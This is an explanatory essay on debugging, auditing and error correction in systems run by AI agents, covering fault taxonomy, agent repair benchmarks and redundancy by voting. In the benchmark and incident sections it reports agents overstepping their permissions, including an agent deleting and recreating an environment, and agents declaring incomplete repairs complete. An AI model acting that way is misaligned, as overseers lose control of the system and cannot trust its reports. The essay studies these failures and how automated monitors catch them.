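# Debugging and auditing systems run by AI

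## What is an AI-managed system, and why is it hard to inspect?

An AI-managed system is a technical system in which AI models choose and carry out the operating actions, with people supervising some or none of them. It may be a group of web servers, a telephone network, a company's source code or a chain of research experiments. Older automation in these settings runs on rules written by a programmer. If a script restarts a server whenever the server stops responding, another programmer can find that rule by reading the script. An AI model's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data instead of a written list of rules, so even its makers cannot read the model to predict how it will handle an alarm that nobody has seen before.

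This makes it harder for engineers to work out why the system broke, and for outsiders such as customers, insurers and regulators to decide whether to believe the owner's claims about it.

A hypothetical hosting company keeps other firms' websites online, and its AI agents make 1,000 configuration changes a day. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. It checks the state of the servers, picks an action, carries it out with a software tool, checks the result and starts again. A configuration change alters a setting, such as how much memory a program may use or which machine serves which website.

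### The layers

The lowest layer is the model's weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that training produced. The model does arithmetic on these numbers to turn its input text into its next words, and everything an agent does starts with this computation. The hosting company probably rents the model from an AI developer, which may replace it with a newer version.

The layer above the weights is the instructions, which include standing orders, playbooks for known problems and worked examples, all in ordinary language. *AI in SRE*, by Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent named AI Operator that responds first to alarms in the company's live services. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.) Its instructions include examples of how human experts investigated similar incidents. Anyone can read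 such instructions, but a model won't necessarily follow them the way a computer follows code.

Tools are the programs an agent uses to inspect and change the system. Without them, a model only produces text. Google's tools range from searching logs to shifting traffic between data centres. An agent there can't run a raw script on live services, so it sends a request to a separate control program, which checks it before carrying it out.

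Most AI-managed systems have more than one agent. AI Operator can start sub-agents for deeper analysis, and Google is adopting a common protocol that lets specialised agents exchange messages. One agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can pass from one agent to the next.

All of these agents run on serving hardware and software, which are the chips that do the arithmetic and the programs that queue requests and feed them to the model. A bug in this layer can make the model's answers worse even if nobody has changed its weights or instructions. The last layer is the managed system itself, the servers and databases that customers use. Engineers have decades of experience with that layer but very little with the others.

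Different parties hold different layers. In the hosting company's case, the AI developer has the weights, a cloud provider may own the chips, and the company has the instructions, tools and servers, so none of them can inspect the whole system.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms for what goes wrong in a system, working back from the effect on users to the cause. A failure is the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

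Suppose that on Monday one of the hosting company's agents, trying to save memory, lowers the limit on simultaneous connections to a shop's database from 500 to 200. This wrong setting is the fault, and it stays dormant for four days because the shop never needs more than 150 connections. On Friday evening a sale begins, 400 customers arrive together, and requests pile up in a queue. The overfull queue is the error, and it is latent until a monitor detects it. The failure occurs when the checkout page times out for a customer. With a smaller sale, the queue might have drained by itself. Many errors never reach the user, as Avižienis and colleagues point out.

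By Friday the agents have made about 4,000 more changes, and an engineer might suspect any of them first. The word "adjudged" in the definition is also important, because somebody has to decide how far back to trace the cause and could stop at any layer.

| Layer | How the wrong limit could have begun there |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Training left the model with a tendency to treat spare capacity as waste |
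| Instructions | The playbook has a line about cutting unused connections and no exception for sales |
| Tools | The monitoring tool showed average connections, not the peak |
| Many agents | A second agent passed on the peak figure for a different database |
| Serving hardware and software | A bug cut off the end of long inputs, where the date of the sale stood |
| Managed system | An undocumented backup job takes up connections that the agent could not see |

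An engineer can correct the database by setting the limit back to 500. But if the playbook caused the fault, the agents may lower the limit again next week, or lower the limits of forty other shops.

Debugging means finding the fault behind a failure and removing it. Error correction is broader and covers any mechanism that detects a wrong state and restores a right one, whether or not anybody finds the fault. The hosting company's software might restart the database and empty the queue, so that the shop works again within a minute but the limit stays at 200. Or it might perform a rollback, returning the settings to Sunday's version, which removes the bad limit without anyone learning that it was bad. Avižienis and colleagues also make this distinction, classing detection and recovery as fault tolerance and diagnosis as fault removal.

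An audit is an examination of a system, or of claims about it, by someone who did not build it. The shop's insurer might send an auditor to check whether engineers approve every database change, as the company's contract promises. The company could pass or fail that audit whether or not the shop went down that week.

Calling a system "self-correcting" doesn't mean much until somebody says what the system includes. In the 2004 paper, Avižienis and colleagues say that maintenance differs from fault tolerance in that it involves an external agent, such as a repairman. But they add that repair counts as fault tolerance within a larger system that includes the repairers. So when an AI agent resets the limit to 500, an outsider has repaired the system if the system is only the database, but the system has corrected itself if it is the whole company.

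### How much AI already manages

Nearly all the evidence on this comes from companies describing themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes this complaint specifically about the use of AI to do AI research, where outsiders' knowledge depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

Google gives the most detailed account of AI running live services. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade autonomy from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where the system handles an incident from first alarm to confirmed recovery, trying new remedies if the first ones don't work. Google's AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations, so it investigates and proposes a remedy, but a human engineer must accept it. For minor incidents it works at L3 and acts without asking. Google reports that AI Operator has run across "thousands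 of incidents", but doesn't say what share of all its incidents this is or how often the agent was right. The paper gives a more precise result for a more limited tool, which only suggests a likely cause to the engineer on duty. Google reports that in controlled comparisons this tool cut the average time to get an incident under control by 10%.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It covers how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main results, all self-reported by Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Claude "leads" 26% of the research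 and development work, up from under 1% in February.

"Leads" here means AL4, the fifth of six steps on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic puts more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none of it at AL5. It based these shares on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company conceded that the field has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk.

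Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor metrics such as the 26%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an early outside assessment in November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the gain. The main result concerns speed, so it doesn't confirm the 26%, though it points in the same direction.

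Both companies are atypical because they build AI models and employ many people who can supervise them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which software engineering made up nearly half of all agent tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, while other industries had barely started. A hosting company is close to software engineering, where agents are common, but this evidence suggests that hospitals and water utilities are some way behind in using them.

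### Four sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how a machine-learning system works. Each reason calls for a different remedy, and giving an auditor access to the system addresses only one of the three.

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle. Companies hide weights, instructions and logs from competitors and attackers, and sometimes from critics. Access, which ranges from sending inputs and reading outputs to examining the weights themselves, removes this obstacle for the people who have it but helps everyone else much less. METR saw a great deal inside Anthropic and could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers of the report have to rely on METR's account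 of that evidence, which is better than relying on Anthropic's alone, but they can't check it themselves.

Burrell's second source of opacity is lack of expertise, since most people can't read code. Access to the files doesn't help an auditor who can't read them, but training the auditor or hiring an expert does. AI-managed systems make the shortage of expertise worse. The failed checkout page could have begun with a database setting or with a model's training, and someone who can judge the first usually can't judge the second.

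The third source is the one that defeats experts too. Burrell's examples were modest by present standards, among them a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. One might expect such a network to look for a loop or a vertical stroke, as a person would. It doesn't divide the task into steps of that kind, and its weights, printed out in full, don't explain to a human reader why it took a 7 for a 1. The mismatch is between arithmetic over very many numbers at once and the way people reason. An auditor with complete access to a large model's weights has the same problem with billions of numbers. Research tools can recover part of the explanation, but permission to look recovers none of it. (Whether people can be justified in relying on something opaque in this way is a dispute among philosophers.)

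Systems run by agents add a fourth source of difficulty, the volume and speed of machine actions. It differs in kind from the third. Any engineer can fully understand the change from 500 to 200, but there are 999 others that day. Reviewing all 1,000 at ten minutes each would take 21 people working an eight-hour day. Looking at changes one at a time would also not cover the interactions between them, and 1,000 changes make 499,500 possible pairs.

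Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about 370 a second. If a person needed ten seconds to read each one, the company would need some 17,000 full-time readers. Instead, by its own account in Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second automated system reviews the transcripts (the full records of agents' runs) afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

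Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that each autonomous decision becomes "fully auditable" if agents log their reasoning and every action leaves a trace. That may be true of a single decision, provided the logged reasoning is what produced the action, but it isn't true of all the decisions taken together. They more or less concede this about AI-written code, where line-by-line review can't keep up with four to ten times the volume, and reviewers who try get tired and start approving whatever arrives.

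Full access doesn't remove this fourth kind of opacity either, because the auditor still has too many records to read. An auditor who reads only a sample may miss the one change that mattered. Software can sort the records first, but for records this varied it will often be another AI model, with weights that nobody can read either.

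## Should people debug it, or let it correct itself?

With 1,000 configuration changes a day, the hosting company can't have an engineer trace every fault. It could instead let software restart whatever stops working or roll back the settings, and have people look for the cause only if that fails. Most people already treat a frozen laptop this way. It is less clear whether this approach suits systems that other firms depend on, or what changes when AI agents can try to diagnose the fault as well as restart the system.

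### The case for leaving it alone

The obvious argument for letting a system correct itself is speed, since a restart may take a minute while a diagnosis can take an hour with customers waiting. When part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, failed in October 2025, engineers needed 50 minutes to identify the source of the trouble, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Supporters of debugging can reply that a company should restart first and investigate afterwards. That works only if the company saves a copy of the failed state before restarting, because a restart usually wipes the memory that held the evidence.

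Restarts also work surprisingly often. Many faults do damage by building up, such as a memory leak or a growing queue, and a restart clears the buildup. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on ITBench, a set of IT incidents for testing AI agents, where a loop that only restarted programs could clear the alarm in 8 of 18 repair problems. The defect remained all eight times, so whether this counts as success depends on how soon the alarm returns and how much harm the recurrence does.

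Human repairs can also add faults, because a patch is another change to code or configuration, often written in a hurry. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents, though that figure doesn't separate patches from other changes. AI repairs carry the same risk. Clark and colleagues cite a report that AI-generated code introduces 1.7 times more defects than human-written code. These risks are a reason to restore a version that already worked rather than have a person or an AI write something new.

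Debugging access is a security risk too. An engineer who examines a live system needs an account that can read its logs and memory, and often change its settings. Anyone who steals the account gets the same access. But an AI agent that repairs the system also needs that access, day and night. Only simple mechanisms, such as a fixed restart rule, can work without that access.

AWS had trouble with such powers in December 2025, with no attacker involved. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to an AWS system, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also said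 that the event affected only a cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. The Stack quotes the company as saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, according to a spokesperson's statement in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called that claim false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

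The two accounts of December conflict less than their tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and nobody disputes that the permissions were too broad. Which of these counts as the fault depends on how far back people trace the cause, as with the shop's connection limit. Deleting and rebuilding is an extreme form of restart, and it might have been sensible on a test server. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, although The Stack noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents.

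### When the automation is part of the fault

The October outage came from conventional automation that AWS had designed to recover from trouble by itself. It began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. The machines behind the name change constantly, so AWS automated the updates to its directory entries. A program called the Planner writes lists of addresses, called plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, each try to install the latest plan. They work independently in separate zones so that if one breaks, the others can carry on.

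On the night of October 19 one Enactor ran unusually slowly. Before starting, it had correctly confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force. While it worked through its list, a second Enactor installed a much newer plan everywhere and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's regional address with its own old one. The second Enactor deleted that plan as out of date, which left the directory entry empty. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from installing another plan. Engineers had to restore the directory by hand, which they did at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

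Three copies protect against the breakdown of one, but they help much less when a flaw in their shared logic makes all three fail, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An AI-managed system is exposed to the same problem if the agent that makes a change and the agent that reviews it run on the same model, since both then have its blind spots. The hosting company could reduce this overlap by using a different model or an ordinary script as the checker, but two different models can still be misled by the same wrong log.

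Automatic repair also needs a signal to trigger it. AWS had built its support site to bypass an account-lookup subsystem if that subsystem failed to respond. During the outage the subsystem did respond, but with invalid data, so the bypass never started and the site blocked legitimate customers. To the automation, this was a silent error, a wrong result that looks normal. People miss silent errors too, sometimes for longer than machines do. But someone has to find out what the detector misses before anyone can improve it, and people have no reason to investigate if the policy is to restart the system and move on.

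Later that morning the automation made the opposite mistake. Health checks failed on healthy machines because new machines had entered service before their network settings arrived. The system kept removing machines and putting them back, and eventually took so much capacity out of service that some customers' connections failed. Engineers stopped this by turning off automatic failover.

Restarts did fix one part of AWS that night. The program that manages the physical servers had so much overdue work that each job timed out before it could finish, and the retries lengthened the queue. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines. This emptied the queues, and the program had recovered about 75 minutes later. This supports using restarts, but AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation, and people worked out which machines to restart only after several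 other steps had failed.

### How well do AI agents diagnose and repair?

If an agent could find the cause of a failure as reliably as an engineer, the company wouldn't have to choose between a slow investigation and restarting the system without knowing what went wrong. Researchers test how well agents find causes using benchmarks, which are sets of standard failures whose causes are known.

Diagnosis has improved quickly. OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, contains 335 failures in recorded data, and an agent may have to identify the faulty component, the cause and the time the failure began. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that the best previously published system scored 34% to 47%, depending on the dataset. Without its file of troubleshooting knowledge, that system scored 10% to 16%. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's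 *ITBench-AA* reported that frontier models scored below 50% on incident diagnosis.

By October, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had reported much higher figures. The study drew 90 cases from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA and ITBench, and let general-purpose agents investigate as they liked. In the best run, which used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-6.1 Sol, the first answer was right in 88.9% of cases, compared with 38.9% for the best statistical method. Each case cost about 26 cents and took under five minutes. The task was easier than OpenRCA's in one respect, because an agent only had to name the faulty component. The study also excluded cases with several faults and cases in which neither a model nor an automatic check could find evidence of the fault in the data. The 88.9% therefore applies only to single faults that left detectable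 evidence in the data, and the sample may not include silent errors like the one that locked customers out of AWS's support site.

A correct answer can also rest on poor evidence. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) cites results from OpenRCA 2.0 in which agents named a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from cause to symptom only 61.5% of the time. Engineers planning to change a system on an agent's advice need to know how the fault led to the symptom, as well as which service was at fault.

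Repair is harder than diagnosis. Clark and colleagues gave agents 90 problems on live systems, including 34 from the earlier benchmarks ITBench and AIOpsLab. On those 34, the best agent repaired 83.3%. Across all 90, Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 did best, getting both the diagnosis and the repair right 60.7% of the time. Its rate was only 28.2% on the 13 problems that involved new kinds of failure, such as faulty disks or faults that make each other worse. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the rates are probably out of date, though the drop on unfamiliar failures may last longer.

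In the same experiment, agents fixed many problems without a correct diagnosis. After a wrong diagnosis, they still succeeded in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and on whether the researchers had added distracting faults. A correct diagnosis helped every agent, raising the success rate to between 68% and 89%. Clark and colleagues didn't repeat their check after a wait or a restart, so some of the repairs may have been temporary.

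In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) checked each repair again after the agent had finished, by restarting the affected service or triggering the fault again. They ran ten combinations of model and agent software on 20 repair tasks, for 3,000 trials in all. The best combination passed 64.3% of the time. In 782 of the 1,948 failures, a change that was in place when the agent declared success didn't survive the restart or the next trigger. The old objection to restarts, that a cleared symptom comes back, therefore also applies to agents that do much more than restart. In 448 of the failures, the agent had changed something it had no permission to change.

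Tian and colleagues tested agents under continuous pressure, with about 60 overlapping faults in a run. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100, earning most of its points for grouping alarms and locating causes, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. With the model Kimi K2.5, five of the nine AI methods left users with worse service than if nobody had acted. The conditions were harsh. About six faults were active at a time, most lasted between four and twelve minutes, and the agent had less than two minutes per turn. The two models were also cheap, at under 8 dollars a run. A current frontier model would probably do better, but nobody has published that test.

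| Benchmark | Size | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, in Gopal and Krishnan | 335 failures | Every requested detail of the cause is right | 34–47%, by dataset |
| ITBench-AA, by Artificial Analysis and IBM | 59 tasks | Faulty component identified | Below 50% |
| RCAtlas, by Bi and colleagues | 90 cases | First-named component is right | 88.9% |
| SREGym, by Clark and colleagues | 90 problems | Right diagnosis and working repair | 60.7% |
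| Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues | 20 tasks | Repair survives load and restart | 64.3% |
| SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues | About 60 faults a run | Repair while the fault is active | 2.4% |

None of these six results comes with a human score on the same tasks, so it is hard to say whether 64% is good. Fu and colleagues do cite one comparison, from DBA-Bench, a set of 106 database tasks. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. If that gap holds elsewhere, it is too early to hand all repair over to automated systems, at least where a bad repair can destroy data.

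### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

An agent that works without supervision has to notice its own mistakes. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had language models review their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback on whether they were right. The models struggled to improve, and sometimes their accuracy fell. *CausalOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about causes, still describes self-correction as often inconsistent without reliable outside feedback. It also mentions SCoRe, a 2025 method that trains models by trial and error to correct themselves over several attempts. Part of the weakness may therefore come from how developers train the models.

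An agent can repeat a mistake when it checks its work using the same information. Suppose the hosting company's agent cuts the shop's connection limit to 200 because its monitoring tool reports only the average number of connections. When asked to check its work, the agent reads the same average and approves the same limit. To notice the mistake, it needs new information, such as a failed checkout.

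Extra thinking time doesn't seem to be a substitute. Fu and colleagues ran eight models at five levels of reasoning effort. The pass rate rose only from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average cost more than doubled. Bi and colleagues found gains of two to four percentage points, and their agents mostly used the extra effort to run more queries without changing their answers. Both results are consistent with the older finding, though neither test isolates self-correction.

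A live system can supply the missing feedback. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, nobody told the agents whether their diagnoses were right, but after a wrong one they could often see that the failure remained and try again. One agent, Stratus, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. It eventually fixed 61.5% of the problems it had misdiagnosed.

Self-correction depends on the failure staying visible and the agent continuing to look. On the tasks with several faults in Incident-Arena, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials. They declared the job complete in 549 of those, and only 15 of the 595 passed. It seems reasonable to let an agent correct itself where it will see a customer's request fail if it was wrong, and much less so where only the agent checks its work.

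### When is a restart enough?

Suppose a program at the hosting company freezes 20 times a year, and each restart costs 500 dollars in refunds and staff time, for a total of 10,000 dollars a year. A restart doesn't fix 1% of the freezes, perhaps because the program has already corrupted a customer's data, and each of these costs 200,000 dollars. The expected loss from them is 20 × 0.01 × 200,000, or 40,000 dollars a year. Leaving the fault alone therefore costs an expected 50,000 dollars a year. An engineer could find and remove the cause for 12,000 dollars. That is more than a year of restarts costs, but the repair would pay for itself in about three months when the other losses are included.

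More generally, let n be the number of recurrences a year, r the cost of a restart, p the share of recurrences that a restart doesn't contain, and L the loss from each of those. Leaving the fault in place costs n × (r + p × L) a year, and finding the cause pays for itself within a year if it costs less than that. In the example, each recurrence costs 2,500 dollars on average, but 2,000 of that comes from an event that happens about once in five years, so a manager won't see it in an ordinary year's bills.

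The result depends heavily on p, the chance that a restart fails, which the company can't measure. Diagnosis breaks even within the year if one restart in 2,000 fails. After 20 successful restarts in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 successes in a row, or 300 years at 20 restarts a year. So a clean record of restarts is weak evidence that restarting is safe. To judge whether it is safe, someone has to work out what the fault could damage, which is part of diagnosing it.

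Restoring service is enough when the company has good reason to think L is small. If the program only displays web pages and stores nothing, a failed restart might cost 5,000 dollars. Leaving the fault in place then costs 11,000 dollars a year, so spending 12,000 on an engineer isn't worthwhile if the company will replace the program within the year. Monitors also have to catch every recurrence, because a missed one won't trigger a restart and isn't included in the estimated cost. If the number of freezes rises from 20 to 40, the fault is changing and the old estimate of L may be wrong too.

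Debugging can be worth paying for even if it might fail or do harm. If a lasting repair would save 50,000 dollars a year, a 24% chance of achieving one is enough to justify the engineer's 12,000-dollar cost on the first year's savings alone. If the repair is certain to work but might introduce a new fault that costs 200,000 dollars, it is still worth making on the same basis as long as the risk of that fault is below 19%.

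Cheap AI diagnosis further strengthens the argument for finding causes. At 26 cents a case, the hosting company could have an agent propose a cause for every restart and pay an engineer to check only those where a mistake would be expensive. The engineer's time would then be the main cost, and some checking will be needed while even the best agent is wrong about one case in nine. Finding causes also provides material for improving agents. Gopal and Krishnan raised their agent's score from 14.1% to 35.9% on part of OpenRCA by giving it rules drawn from failures whose causes were already known. A company that stops finding causes stops collecting such examples, and its engineers may also get out of practice.

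The formula is least useful for a fault that has caused only one failure, because n is then a guess and the decision has to be based on L. After its October outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide without waiting to see how often the directory entry would be empty. It said it would fix the timing flaw before turning them on again.

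## How is error correction designed into the system?

A company that lets its systems correct themselves still has to build the mechanism that notices a wrong action and undoes it. It can't rely on agents that seldom make mistakes, because small error rates compound. Suppose one of the hosting company's agents moves a customer to another data centre in 1,000 steps, and every step has to be right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. At 99.99% a step, the chance rises to about 90%, but for a job with 10,000 steps it is again about 37%. Instead of depending on an ever better model, the company can expect mistakes and correct each one before the next step depends on it.

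### Redundancy and voting

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His basic method is to give the same input to three copies of a part and pass on the answer that at least two of them give.

If each of three copies errs independently with probability η, their majority vote is wrong when two or three of them err, which has probability 3η² − 2η³. When η is 10%, that is 2.8%. With five copies, at least three have to err, which lowers the probability to 0.9%.

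Voting helps more when each copy is already reliable. If each copy has an error rate of one in 1,000, a majority of three is wrong about three times in a million, and the 1,000-step move succeeds 99.7% of the time instead of 37%. But the agents have to vote at every step. If three agents each carried out the whole move alone and the company compared only the results, at least two would be right just 31% of the time, which is worse than using one agent. Von Neumann addressed the same problem by adding parts he called restoring organs, whose only function was to clean up the signal before errors accumulated.

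The part that counts the votes can fail too. If it gives the wrong result 1% of the time, the 2.8% error rate rises to 3.7%, and in this design no number of copies will bring it below 1%. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, pointed out that one would then need votes on the votes. Von Neumann's solution was to replace every wire with a large bundle of wires and read the message from whether nearly all or very few of them carried a signal. This works, but in Shannon's example it takes 60,000 times as much equipment to reduce a part's error rate from one in 200 operations to one in 10²⁰.

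The hosting company has an easier problem than von Neumann did, because a few lines of ordinary code can count the votes of three AI agents, and that code will be far more reliable than the agents. The agents' errors must also be independent, which is harder to achieve.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose every copy gets the same 2% of cases wrong, perhaps because the monitoring tool reports average connections when the agents need the peak. Each copy errs independently on 8.2% of the remaining cases, so its overall error rate is still 10%. Testing a single copy would give the same result as before, but voting now helps much less.

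| Voters | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if 2% of cases defeat every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Any larger number | Approaches 0% | Never below 2% |

Even a small proportion of shared errors also makes a long job much more likely to go wrong. If all three voters share a tenth of their errors in the 1,000-step move, the chance of a perfect move falls from 99.7% to about 90%.

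It is fair to assume that hardware parts wear out independently of one another. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this assumption doesn't carry over to software, where the faults come from the design. Three copies of one program will fail on the same input. Engineers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate programmers write several versions from the same specification and the computer takes a majority vote on their outputs.

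Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers ran all 27 versions on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

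The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

The shared faults came from mistakes in reasoning that seem easy to make. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, handled an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. Each common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in versions from both universities, so mixing programmers from the two didn't help. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder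 than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

Proponents of N-version programming objected so strongly that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper made fairly modest claims. It covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and they wrote that the method could still be useful but might be less reliable than the formula predicts. It is hard to find out how much less reliable. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

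N-version programming used to be mostly confined to safety-critical systems because it was expensive. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. The hosting company could ask three models, each from a different developer, to write or check every change. Their work would be independent only to the extent that the models fail in different ways.

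*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The first had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and the second had 71 models answering 14,042. When two models both got a question on the first leaderboard wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, averaged across all pairs of models, compared with 12.7% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On the second, the average was 60%, compared with 33%. In a third test, 20 models scored 1,800 résumé-job pairs, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

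Random picking is a rather weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge something close to this. But the reason two models agree on a wrong answer makes no difference to a vote. More importantly, their measure doesn't show how often two models err on the same question, so nobody can put the 42% directly into the voting formula.

Buying models from different developers reduces shared mistakes only modestly. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for their accuracy and other features. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. The models in the study are old, but that pattern gives little reason to expect newer models to make more varied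 mistakes.

The same problem affects a reviewing agent. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong where it had erred itself. A weak reviewer at the hosting company would therefore hold up good changes as well as let bad ones through. When models err differently, the company can still make some use of their disagreement by having the software stop and ask an engineer instead of accepting the majority answer.

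### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested MAKER, a system that uses voting among language models, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks in a single attempt, but almost never with many more.

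MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and split the task as finely as possible, so that each call to the model covers one move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. It doesn't receive the rest of the history, so a long record can't cause errors.

The software asks for answers to the same step until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues show that if each answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

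1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

where k is the required lead. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a lead of three, a step goes wrong about once in a billion, so a million steps have roughly a 99.9% chance of being perfect. With an error rate of one in 100, the same lead gives only a 34% chance, but raising the lead from three to four brings it to 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is why the method is affordable at this length.

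The final version of MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) or in the wrong format, and asks again. In early trials, a program repaired badly formatted answers so as not to waste them. The researchers then noticed that a malformed or very long answer was often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The error rate was about 1 in 1,000 for most answers, but roughly 1 in 10 for those longer than about 700 tokens. The main benefit of discarding these answers was fewer steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, a kind of error that voting handles badly.

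The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly, but step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other step. The wrong answers identified disk 14, which was at the bottom of a peg, as the top disk, and some of them matched each other. Errors had looked independent in a preliminary test, because no step went wrong both times in two runs over 10,000 random steps. A sample of that size can easily miss a rare common cause.

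One fair objection is that a short conventional program solves this puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept that and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a long task without making a mistake. But the puzzle is unusually well suited to voting. The researchers decided in advance what counted as a step and gave every call a complete strategy, under which each position has one correct next move. Correct answers are therefore identical, and software can count matching answers without evaluating them.

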